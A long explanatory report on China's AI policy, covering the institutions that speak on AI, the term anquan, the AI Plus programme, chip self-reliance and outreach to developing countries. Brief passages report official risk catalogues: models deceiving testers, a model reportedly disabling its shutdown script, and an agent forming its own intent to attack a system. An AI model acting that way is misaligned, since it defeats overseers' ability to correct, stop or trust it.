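# China's development-first AI policy and its official warnings of catastrophic risk

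## Who speaks for China on AI, and what the key words mean

The Chinese government's top priority in artificial intelligence (AI) is to develop the technology and put it to everyday use, and it expects safety measures to support that development, not halt it. Since 2024, Chinese officials have also warned that AI could escape human control. On September 14, 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun deplored "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" when asked at a press conference about American executives' calls to slow AI development. The same day, TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which calls for vigilance over whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

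The two statements came from different offices with different audiences, and neither office sets the country's AI policy.

### From Xi Jinping down to the newspapers

The highest authorities on China's AI policy are Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, and the Politburo, the group of some twenty leaders he heads. The Party directs the government, so Xi's speeches carry more authority than anything a ministry publishes. Xi himself has said little about AI, and an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk counted his remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 among "precious few utterances" on the subject.

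Xi made those remarks at a study session (*jiti xuexi*, "collective study"). The Politburo holds one roughly every six weeks, usually on an afternoon after a full meeting, according to the translators' notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Each session covers a single issue, normally with a lecture by an outside expert, after which Xi speaks. Party staff choose the expert and shape the lecture to the leader's priorities, with as many as three dress rehearsals. One professor described preparing for more than three months for a session in 2013. ChinaTalk's contributor therefore argues that the sessions mostly publicise a view the leader already holds, though new policy sometimes follows. The public gets no transcript, only a summary from the state news agency Xinhua. Two sessions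 have dealt with AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025.

Lower-level bodies repeat wording from China's top leaders. In April 2025 Xi asked for systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. Both phrases appear two months later in TC260's framework, in one short paragraph on preventing loss of control. Some wording also moves from lower-level bodies to the leadership. ChinaTalk's contributor noticed that Xi's monitoring phrase resembled papers that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, had circulated at a summit in Paris shortly before.

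The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the Party's aims into programmes for ministries and provinces to carry out. Its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also scheduled laws and ethical rules for AI. The State Council also issued AI Plus, the 2025 programme for putting AI into most of the economy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency under the State Council, drafts the five-year plans and steers investment. China still has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into broader legislation.

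AI companies deal mostly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It has both a Party name and a state name, so one office can look like two. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster's site, lists the regulator's data centre under the Party name, while Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the same centre under the state name. The CAC's regulations are binding on companies, which must file a public chatbot's model with it before launch. The safety frameworks are only guidance. TC260 (the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) writes them with research institutes and firms, under the CAC's direction. It released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) and *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, two notices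 from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

News reports often credit these documents to a higher authority than the body that wrote them. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", and Reuters attributed version 2.0 to the CAC. This overstates the documents' authority, but not greatly, since the CAC's own data centre helped to write the latest one.

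The foreign ministry speaks to foreign audiences, and its spokespeople are a good guide to China's diplomatic position but a poor one to what regulators are doing at home. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, watches for threats from abroad. On 13 September 2026 its head, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

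Among publications, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, carries the most doctrinal weight, which is why its November 2026 essay on an "intelligence explosion" that might threaten human survival drew attention. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

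*People's Daily* is the Central Committee's newspaper. Its editorials state the leadership's position, while its interviews give the view of the person interviewed. In one interview (People's Daily, 2026), the AI scholar Zeng Yi argued that it would be better to slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety. By publishing this opinion, the editors signalled that it was permissible, but they did not adopt it. *Global Times*, a tabloid from the same publishing house, has more freedom to be rude, and its editorials do not commit any ministry to anything. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a *Global Times* editorial of 13 September 2026 called an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "Cold War playbook".

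Scholars have no authority of their own, but they supply ideas and explain official texts afterwards. Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, the two experts who have lectured the Politburo on AI, had both spoken publicly about the technology's dangers. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that version 2.0 of the framework guards humanity's long-term survival (China Daily, 2025). The CAC's decision to publish this reading gives it more standing than a journal article would have, but the words are still Wang's.

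### Anquan: safety and security in one word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from enemies and disorder. TC260 translates it as "safety" in the title of its framework, but the committee's own English name uses "cybersecurity". The same word appears in the Chinese name of the Ministry of State Security.

One sentence from the April 2025 session says that China must ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. It is hard to translate because *anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure". "Safe" would mean that engineers must build systems that do not injure or mislead users, while "secure" would mean that China must keep out hackers, end its dependence on foreign suppliers and prevent political trouble. CSET's translators chose "safe". DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, had chosen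 "secure" for the same phrase in 2018, and an editor's note in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session says that the right English varies with the context and is rarely perfect.

Context often doesn't settle whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security", because the writers mean both. TC260's catalogue of *anquan* risks includes models that invent facts, models that deceive their testers, and "certain countries" using export controls to cut off chips and software.

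*Anquan* also covers political control, the part of its meaning that foreigners most easily miss. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, examined standards for AI *anquan* that the CAC released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject classed as a threat to national unity in sample test questions. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named no programmes and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's suggested some but also praised official initiatives.

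Analysts disagree about what *anquan* meant in a pledge on AI that 17 Chinese technology companies signed in December 2024. The English version translates the word as "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the pledge closely resembled foreign thinking about catastrophic AI risks. Colville objects that ten of the signatories contributed to the CAC standards, and infers that they understood the word as the Party does, with political security first. His evidence shows that *anquan* includes censorship, but the signatories may also have meant other things, since a company can test one model for both forbidden opinions and dangerous behaviour.

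### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The two overlap only in part. A terrorist could cause a catastrophe by designing a pathogen with a model that stayed under human control. A model that disables the script meant to shut it down is out of control, but it need not hurt anyone. Some models have reportedly done this, and TC260 includes the episode in its framework.

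*Shikong* is also an everyday word, used of skidding cars and lost tempers, and Chinese officials apply it to problems of very different scales. In the framework it describes a single malfunctioning robot, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that misbehave, and the danger that humanity loses control of AI entirely. The CAC's May 2026 guidelines on agents list "operational loss of control" next to ordinary software vulnerabilities. English usage varies too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, surveyed existing definitions, found that they differed, and proposed three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Readers therefore need the surrounding text to tell whether a Chinese warning about *shikong* is about catastrophe.

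Content control, fraud and cyberattack are different problems, though Chinese officials discuss them all as *anquan*. Content control concerns what a model may tell the public, and a chatbot that recounts forbidden history can still be under full technical control. Fraud involves using AI to deceive people, for instance with a cloned voice, and cyberattack involves using it to break into computer systems. TC260 lists illegal output among the faults of models and their data, cyberattack among the risks of using AI, and escape from human control among the wider effects on society.

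The categories overlap in one case the committee describes, in which an agent pursuing a legitimate task forms its own intention to attack a system and carries out the attack. This would be both a cyberattack and a loss of control, and it would also be a catastrophe if it brought down a national power grid.

### "Coordinate development and security"

The Party's standard phrase for pursuing growth and guarding against danger under a single plan is *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), "coordinate development and security". Officials also use it for finance, food and energy. The phrase doesn't specify how fast development should go. Zeng Yi, for example, used it in *People's Daily* immediately before his advice to slow down.

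A variant, *fazhan yu anquan bingzhong*, gives development and security equal weight, and CNR originally used it in the headline of its report on version 3.0. The framework itself is less even. In a single sentence, TC260 affirms equal weight, then calls innovation and development the "first task" (*diyi yaowu*) and risk prevention the "starting point and end point" of the work. This wording ranks development first, so a local official dividing a budget would probably prioritize it.

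Analysts pay attention to the wording of Party texts because drafters repeat set phrases for years, so a new word, or an old one in a new place, is seldom an accident. Officials have a stronger reason to pay attention. As Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in DigiChina's forum, Xi uses study sessions to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy, and careers depend on catching those signals. The 2018 summary had phrases about meeting practical needs in the body of the text. The 2025 summary had "oriented toward applications" beside self-reliance in the title and opening paragraph, which ChinaTalk's contributor read as a push to spread existing technology. The 2025 title includes the word "orderly" but does not mention risk, which appears in the fifth of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech, after a clause about AI's unprecedented opportunities.

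Specialists drew different lessons from that same summary. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed, and by the lack of any mention of large language models or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Singer read the words "unprecedented risks and challenges" as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation working on AI safety, found a whole paragraph on safety unusual for such a high-level text, but pointed out that Xi had named no specific danger. Reading a text for its word order can show what the drafters wanted officials to notice, but not whether officials then acted on it.

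### Turning points, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: The State Council publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- 31 October 2018: The Politburo holds its first study session on AI.
- October 2023: Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative, which TC260 later cites as the basis for its frameworks.
- July 2024: The Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, calls for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.
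- 9 September 2024: TC260 releases version 1.0 of its framework, with China's first explicit official scenario of a future loss of control.
- 25 April 2025: At the second Politburo study session on AI, Xi speaks of "unprecedented" risks.
- August 2025: The State Council launches AI Plus.
- 15 September 2025: TC260 releases version 2.0 and makes preventing loss of control a governing principle.
- May 2026: The CAC and other agencies issue guidelines for AI agents.
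- July 2026: Xi calls in Shanghai for AI to stay under human control, and China and its partners found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- 14 September 2026: TC260 releases version 3.0.
- 16 November 2026: *Qiushi* publishes its essay on the intelligence explosion.
- 20 November 2026: US President Donald Trump, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, announces that the two have agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

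## Beijing's case for development first: growth, self-reliance and AI Plus

Chinese officials defend the development-first policy on two grounds: the economy needs AI, and a country that lacks it is in danger. The second ground makes *anquan* a reason to hurry. Several offices have supplied parts of the argument, and at its strongest it has four premises:

1. Growth is slowing and the workforce is ageing, so China must get more output from each worker.
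2. AI can raise output in almost every trade, but only where people actually use it.
3. A country that buys its chips, software or models abroad can lose them at a foreign government's word, which makes dependence a danger in itself.
4. Other countries will keep building AI whatever China does, and a China without strong AI of its own would face theirs unprepared.

The conclusion is that falling behind is a greater security risk than pressing ahead.

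At a press conference on 3 November 2026, the NDRC said that spreading AI across industries would foster new drivers of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, a newsletter analysis, identifies the old drivers as real estate and the internet. In July, Xi spoke of a rare historic opportunity and compared AI to a *qianlima*, the legendary horse that runs a thousand li in a day, saying he wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary on the speech, said that speed is necessary for development.

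The ageing workforce gets less attention. In its opinions on AI Plus, the State Council (2025) tells officials to put AI agents into jobs that are short of workers and to use AI in elder care. The same paragraph also tells them to soften AI's effects on employment and to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. Beijing would not need to protect jobs if it feared only a shortage of workers, so the ageing workforce is a better argument for automating particular occupations than for automation in general.

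Security officials supply the third and fourth premises. Wang Lihong of the CAC listed five AI *anquan* risks at a press conference on 1 September 2026. The fifth was "technology hegemony", which Wang used to mean both export controls that block supply chains and misleading foreign test reports on other countries' models, according to CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Chen Yixin, the state security minister, included a similar item in the article that named Mythos as a threat. Chen wrote that certain countries use blacklists of firms, technology controls and closed ecosystems to hold others back in the name of national security. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary of the article, also reports Chen's view that the initiative in war belongs to whoever perceives, judges and strikes more precisely through algorithms. Chen urged readers to seize the opportunities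 early and guard against the risks.

Gong Ke, a well-known scientist and educator, stated this conclusion most bluntly in an October 2026 interview published by Caixin, *对话龚克：AI发展必须与安全统一，不发展才是最大的不安全* (2026). The headline says that AI development and *anquan* (safety or security) must go together, and that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (*bu fazhan cai shi zui da de bu anquan*). Gong argued that people cannot demand absolute safety before moving forward. He recommended agile regulation, ethical rules built into engineering design, and monitoring of models throughout their working life.

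Officials put this more mildly. On 17 September 2026, Chen Gang, the Party secretary of Guangxi, told ministers from Southeast Asia that AI's risks are no reason to give up developing it, and that people must learn to use both the accelerator and the brake. According to ifeng's *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展，要学会既‘踩油门’又‘踩刹车’* (2026), the meeting adopted the first point as part of its consensus.

The argument is strong against a country giving up AI alone. It is much weaker against slowing down, especially if rivals slowed down too, because the fourth premise would then no longer hold. The argument also doesn't compare the harm from falling behind with the harm from a permanent loss of control, which would hurt the leading country along with everyone else. Someone who thinks that outcome is likely, rather than remote, would need a further reason to accept the conclusion.

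### What AI Plus contains

AI Plus is the main programme for turning this argument into policy. The State Council adopted the AI Plus opinions on 21 August 2025 and published them five days later. Opinions (*yijian*) of this kind are instructions to ministries and provinces, not laws that a company could break. The name recalls Internet Plus, a 2015 programme in which AI was only the eleventh item. Geopolitechs explains that Internet Plus mostly connected customers with services without changing the services themselves, as when Didi matched passengers with empty taxis. The planners expect AI to change how work is done.

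The opinions cover six areas of action:

- **Science and technology.** Large scientific models and shared datasets should speed up discovery and shorten the path from a discovery to a product. Philosophy and the social sciences are included.
- **Industry.** Factories should use AI from design to operation, farms should use it in breeding and machinery, and service trades such as finance, law and logistics should adopt agents.
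- **Consumption.** The State Council wants AI phones, computers, cars, robots and wearables, along with assistants and companionship apps.
- **Livelihoods.** This covers work, schooling, health care, childcare and care of the elderly.
- **Governance.** Cities should use AI in services, public tenders, disaster prevention, policing and the management of online information.
- **Global cooperation.** China offers open technology and training to developing countries and backs the United Nations as the main forum for AI rules.

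The State Council then lists eight supporting capabilities. It asks for better basic models, with research into new architectures and more efficient model training, and for more data under clearer property rules. The list also covers computing power, including Chinese chips and very large clusters of them. Other items cover open-source communities, training for people, and pilot bases where firms can try out applications. Under the seventh item, the State Council promises public money, government purchasing and work on legislation.

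Security is the eighth item. The State Council names opaque models, invented facts and biased algorithms as the sources of risk, but not loss of control. It also repeats Xi's April 2025 request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Under the heading of pilot bases, it tells officials to improve the rules that tolerate trial and error. Neither item includes a comparable instruction to local officials about when to stop an experiment.

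The targets are for uptake of intelligent devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth. By 2035, China should have fully entered an intelligent economy and society.

### From the State Council to the factory

The NDRC coordinates the programme, and regions and departments adapt it to local conditions. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney notes that the State Council did not specify exactly which activities they must undertake. Ministries and provinces set these out in their own plans.

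Manufacturing has one of the most detailed plans, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. Most of its goals for 2027 are numerical. Manufacturers should make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, and every industrial sector should have specialised models. The targets also include 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical applications and 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Two or three Chinese companies should become dominant in their ecosystems and influential worldwide. The appendices cover individual industries, including aerospace, drugs and semiconductors.

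Numerical targets like these are easy to check, but they can easily be met only on paper. A ministry can count 1,000 agents without knowing whether any of them is worth running, and a firm that wants official recognition can relabel software it already has.

Ruilijie, a metalworking supplier in Qingdao, gives a better idea of what adoption involves. It makes front panels for washing machines, and a small deviation from the design ruins a part. Its manager, Guo Weiwei, credits an AI programming system with cutting about a week from the development of a new order and saving more than 3 million yuan a year through fewer defects, according to Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026). But first a team of 80 people spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings for the system to learn from. If each of them cost 100,000 yuan, a figure chosen only for illustration,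 preparing the drawings would have cost 8 million yuan, and the savings on defects would take almost three years to cover that.

Xinhua also cites the International Labour Organization, which reported in September 2026 that AI had raised efficiency by 20 to 30% at some Chinese manufacturers. This supports the second premise, but the effect on the national economy depends on the average gain, which can't be inferred from gains at some firms.

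Beijing can act more directly through state-owned companies. Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (November 2026) discussed how centrally administered companies would use their resources to seize AI opportunities by 2030. State Grid, the national electricity company, already uses AI to examine drone photographs of power lines around Mount Tai, where steep slopes make inspection dangerous. The system recognises twelve kinds of defect. An employee told Xinhua that it had found 31 hazards in the scenic area this year and made patrols seven times as efficient.

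Provinces are looking for their own niches in AI. Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, plans to take technology from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, adapt it and pass it on to users in Southeast Asia. Chongqing has its own five-year plan for AI, whose priorities include robots and industry-specific agents. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building a national pilot base for industrial software, where it will run 20 demonstration projects. The country has more than 30 such bases, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) of 1 December.

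### Seventy per cent of what?

The United States Studies Centre found no guidance on how to measure the 70% target. Translations also differ on what the target covers. CSET's translation refers to intelligent devices and agents, while Geopolitechs' version adds "other applications". Geopolitechs takes the target to mean that AI will be a daily necessity for more than 70% of people in China, spreading as fast as mobile payment did between 2015 and 2018.

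An invented example shows how much the choice matters. An economy has 1,000 firms, each with 100 workers. Every worker has one computer and does ten tasks a day, which makes 100,000 computers and a million daily tasks. Seven hundred of the firms adopt AI agents. In each of those firms, 40 of the 100 computers run an agent, which does two of that computer's ten daily tasks.

| What is counted | With AI agents | Total | Uptake |
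|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 700 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Devices | 28,000 | 100,000 | 28% |
| Tasks | 56,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.6% |

AI uptake in this economy has reached 70% of firms, but AI would have to do more than twelve times as much work to reach 70% of tasks. If every replacement computer came with an agent already installed, device uptake would eventually reach 100% even if workers never opened the agent.

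The actual figures differ in the same way. An NDRC official said in late 2026 that AI's "overall penetration rate" in key industries had passed 80%. In early December, Wei Wei of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the rate just above 30% for manufacturers over the official size threshold, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Manufacturing is surely a key industry, so the two agencies must be counting different things. According to Xinhua's report from Qingdao, more than a third of large manufacturers use AI in core parts of their business.

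Workplace surveys report the highest rates of AI use. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) of 4 December reported on a survey by the recruitment platform Zhaopin, Peking University and other institutions, in which 97.5% of professionals used AI tools at least weekly. The share using them daily was 47.8%, up from 31.5% a year earlier. A survey by the accounting firm KPMG found that 81% of Chinese companies had AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69% of companies worldwide. These respondents are probably keener on AI than the country as a whole. Chen Yixin put the number of people using AI products at over 500 million in June 2026, or about 36% of a population of 1.4 billion.

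So an official could already declare the 2027 target met using the NDRC's number, while the industry ministry's number would put the country less than halfway there. Even so, AI adoption is clearly rising. Zhaopin's figures for daily use rose by half in a year, and Chinese companies shipped more than 100 million AI phones, computers and other smart devices in the first half of 2026.

The share of tasks matters most for safety. An agent that runs part of a power grid could do a great deal of harm, while a preinstalled phone assistant that nobody opens can do little. The target gives officials a reason to raise uptake, and the published wording contains no instruction to distinguish between the two.

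### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan runs from 2026 to 2030, the second target date for AI Plus. Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said the government would deepen the programme over these years and organise major projects around it. Mining, work at height and disaster response are the first priorities. All three are dangerous, so AI development in these areas serves *anquan* in its most basic sense, by keeping workers alive. Wang also promised more pilot bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care, along with stronger regulation and more international cooperation.

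Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, said at a conference in Wuzhen that China would keep AI a priority in the plan period by concentrating on fundamental research, according to China Daily (2025). Minister of State Security Chen Yixin presented better AI governance as a way to carry out the plan's reforms of the national security system, according to Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026).

ifeng gives the expected size of AI-related industries at the end of the plan as more than 10 trillion yuan. The "core" AI industry now stands at 1.2 trillion yuan, by the figure in Global Times, but the two categories are not the same. "Related" industries could include a carmaker or a phone factory, so nobody should read the pair as a forecast of eightfold growth.

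Zhu Keli, founding dean of the China Institute of New Economy, is close to the programme and wants its pace to vary by sector. Zhu expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, because their problems are clear and the gains measurable. For schools, hospitals and public administration, Zhu advises steady and orderly expansion and warns against adopting AI just because others are doing so. Zhu's caution is about wasted money and poor results, and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

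### Chips and open-weight models

Self-reliance means building the whole chain of chips, software and models without depending on foreign suppliers. The manufacturing plan's first target is for China's core AI technologies to have a "secure and reliable supply" by 2027.

Chips are the weakest part of China's push for self-reliance. Training a large AI model takes thousands of advanced processors, and running it for millions of users takes many more. The United States has progressively tightened its export controls on the best of these chips, though companies could still sell weaker ones to China under licence. According to the United States Studies Centre, Taiwanese firms lead in making advanced chips and American firms in designing them. The centre judged Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, largely successful, especially in electric vehicles, trains and renewable power. It found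 the results more mixed in integrated circuits, the sector that matters most for AI.

Beijing has responded with restrictions of its own. In 2025 it told its largest AI companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, not to buy Nvidia's chips, citing worries about security and remote access. Huawei is expanding its production of high-end chips, while Alibaba and Xiaomi are developing their own. Meanwhile, Washington has lifted part of its controls, allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler, had seen many arguments that this was very bad and found them unconvincing.

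Chinese chipmaking still trails, so the order against Nvidia presumably left the companies it covered with less computing power, at least for a time. Beijing accepted that loss because it judged dependence to be worse. Chinese leaders will therefore slow AI development for the sake of *anquan* when the danger is foreign control of supply, but the order doesn't show whether they would do the same when the danger is the AI system itself.

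Open-weight models help with another kind of dependence, on foreign companies that can close an account or withdraw a service. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and no company can take back the copies people have already downloaded. Chen Yixin counts closed ecosystems among the tools of technological monopoly, and the State Council wants universities to give students course credit for open-source work. Premier Li Qiang promised in July 2025 to "actively promote" open-source AI, Seed Daily reported, and the offer extends to developing countries. Alibaba plans to make its Qwen models the "Android" of the AI era, a free foundation for other companies to build on.

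When Chinese companies publish their models, other Chinese firms can build on them instead of repeating the training, which matters more when chips are scarce. Publishing doesn't solve the shortage, because firms still need chips to run the models.

### Applications or general intelligence?

Many outside observers believe that China wants useful applications while the United States pursues artificial general intelligence. A guest on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* called the Chinese approach "quite different" from an American one that aims at "some kind of almost machine god". The AI Plus opinions fit this view, since their numerical targets are for adoption and they do not use the term "artificial general intelligence". A State Council meeting on 16 October 2026 again called for practical applications to drive innovation.

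Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, disagrees. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that Beijing pursues both widespread use and frontier breakthroughs because each helps the other. Widespread use brings in revenue and public support. Frontier breakthroughs give China technology that foreigners cannot withhold, and better models make better applications.

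Johnson's best evidence is local work on general AI, which the national government would be unlikely to let cities fund if it cared only about applications. In 2020 the city of Beijing, with support from two national ministries, set up an institute for general AI to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. A 2023 municipal policy called for "exploring new paths" towards general AI and for platforms to evaluate it. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a contest that drew more than 300 teams. In April 2025 Shanghai divided general AI into five branches, ranging from robots to brain-inspired systems.

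The national documents support Johnson less clearly. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to plan for *tongyong da moxing*, "general large models", and Johnson concludes that general AI had entered industrial strategy. But the phrase normally means a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, rather than one trained for a specific use such as steelmaking. Johnson also traces the goal of general AI to the 2017 plan, which mentions it in a list of mathematical models and theories, yet he says in the same article that policy in those years did not name it. He infers the goal in AI Plus from the prominence of agents.

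Some passages of the opinions support Johnson's reading. The State Council wants researchers to develop new model architectures and explore several technical paths, and it wants very large chip clusters. It asks young researchers to enter AI's "uncharted territories". A programme for installing existing software would need little of this. The State Council also describes the loop Johnson has in mind, in which demand for new applications produces scientific breakthroughs. The October instruction to let applications drive innovation therefore fits both readings, though analysts often cite such language as evidence for only one.

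China may also emphasise applications because it is short of chips and data. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, told Ren and Yang (2024), in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, that large models could either grow ever bigger or specialise in particular industries. China faced limits on chips and data, Zhou said, and should play to its strengths by specialising. If scarcity is the real reason, the preference for applications could weaken as Chinese chips improve. How companies divide their best processors between training new models and serving existing customers would be better evidence of their aims than slogans.

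The heads of Chinese laboratories sound much more like their American counterparts than the ministries do. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that general AI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, AI that surpasses people. Johnson quotes the remark as a sign of official thinking, but Wu runs a private company that needs to appeal to investors, and the Politburo doesn't necessarily share his ambitions. His ambitions still matter because Alibaba builds some of China's leading models.

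Self-improving AI is part of this outlook too. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, predicted agents that plan tasks, write code, use tools and, to a high degree, upgrade themselves. His *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024) lists such agents among five expected trends, next to AI on phones and in robots, as an ordinary step in engineering. An agent that improves its own method for a task is still far from a system that designs its successor, but work on the first can lead to the second without anyone in government having decided on it.

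*为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, starts with the remark that people talk about general AI with great enthusiasm, and then turns to superintelligence.

On balance, the common view is right about Beijing's targets but understates China's ambitions. Beijing measures its officials by how widely AI spreads, but it also funds frontier research, and China's leading companies say openly that they want to build general AI and systems beyond it. Official warnings about loss of control therefore apply to Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, even when they cite foreign examples.

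## The right to develop: China's AI outreach to the Global South

Abroad, Chinese officials also defend putting development first as a matter of justice. They argue that every country has a right to develop and use AI, so a world in which only a few can do so is badly governed, no matter how safe its models are.

### Unequal access as a failure of governance

Western writers often use "AI governance" to mean limits on what developers may build or release. Chinese officials also use the term (*zhili*) to cover who gets the technology. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July speech in Shanghai, Xi (2026) asked four questions. Three were about living with thinking machines, keeping algorithmic decisions secure and handling ethical problems. The fourth was how to achieve AI for all "when the divide keeps widening". Xi later asked for help for Global South countries,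 partly to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI".

Xi didn't explain what the old injustice was. Early in the speech he recalled the steam engine, electricity and the internet, so he probably meant that countries that missed earlier technological revolutions ended up poor or dominated by foreign powers. Many Chinese people understand their own nineteenth century this way. A photo caption in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) presents the injustice as something China itself might suffer, but Xi's sentence is about the Global South.

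Beijing's reasoning starts from the idea that AI is an "international public good", a phrase in its 2025 action plan. Countries without reliable electricity, data centres or engineers can't use it, and countries that hardly use AI have little influence over its technical standards, so the rules favour those already ahead. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that governance lags behind the technology, is badly fragmented and leaves developing countries seriously under-represented. It adds that cooperation on governance cannot wait or go slowly.

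The usual figures for this imbalance come from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which in 2024 examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of them, while seven countries had joined them all. One of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, so only G7 members could have joined all seven. The count therefore partly reflects which countries belong to such groups.

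UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, repeated the figure of 118 in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. It also reported that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounted for about 40% of the world's corporate spending on research and development of all kinds, not just AI. This is awkward for Beijing because China is on the rich side of the gap.

### An initiative, a resolution and an action plan

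Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Under its principles, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and nobody should use technological monopolies to hold others back. The Initiative also calls for human control of AI and for testing based on level of risk. It states China's own position and is not binding. The equal right is mainly a right not to be obstructed, so a country with plenty of chips could respect it without sharing any.

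The UN resolution on AI capacity-building has much wider backing. Capacity-building means providing the training, equipment and institutions that a country needs to use a technology. China drafted the text, more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024, with American support. The resolution encourages richer countries to help poorer ones. It also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that Beijing can cite against export controls. But like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it is a recommendation and is not legally binding.

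China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. The full text, in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has 13 points, most of them about infrastructure, data, open-source communities, standards and uses in industry. Its typical verbs are "encourage", "support", "promote" and "explore", and it contains no budget or deadlines. The most concrete proposals are in the twelfth point, where China encourages leading AI countries to help developing ones through joint laboratories, training, shared datasets and platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments.

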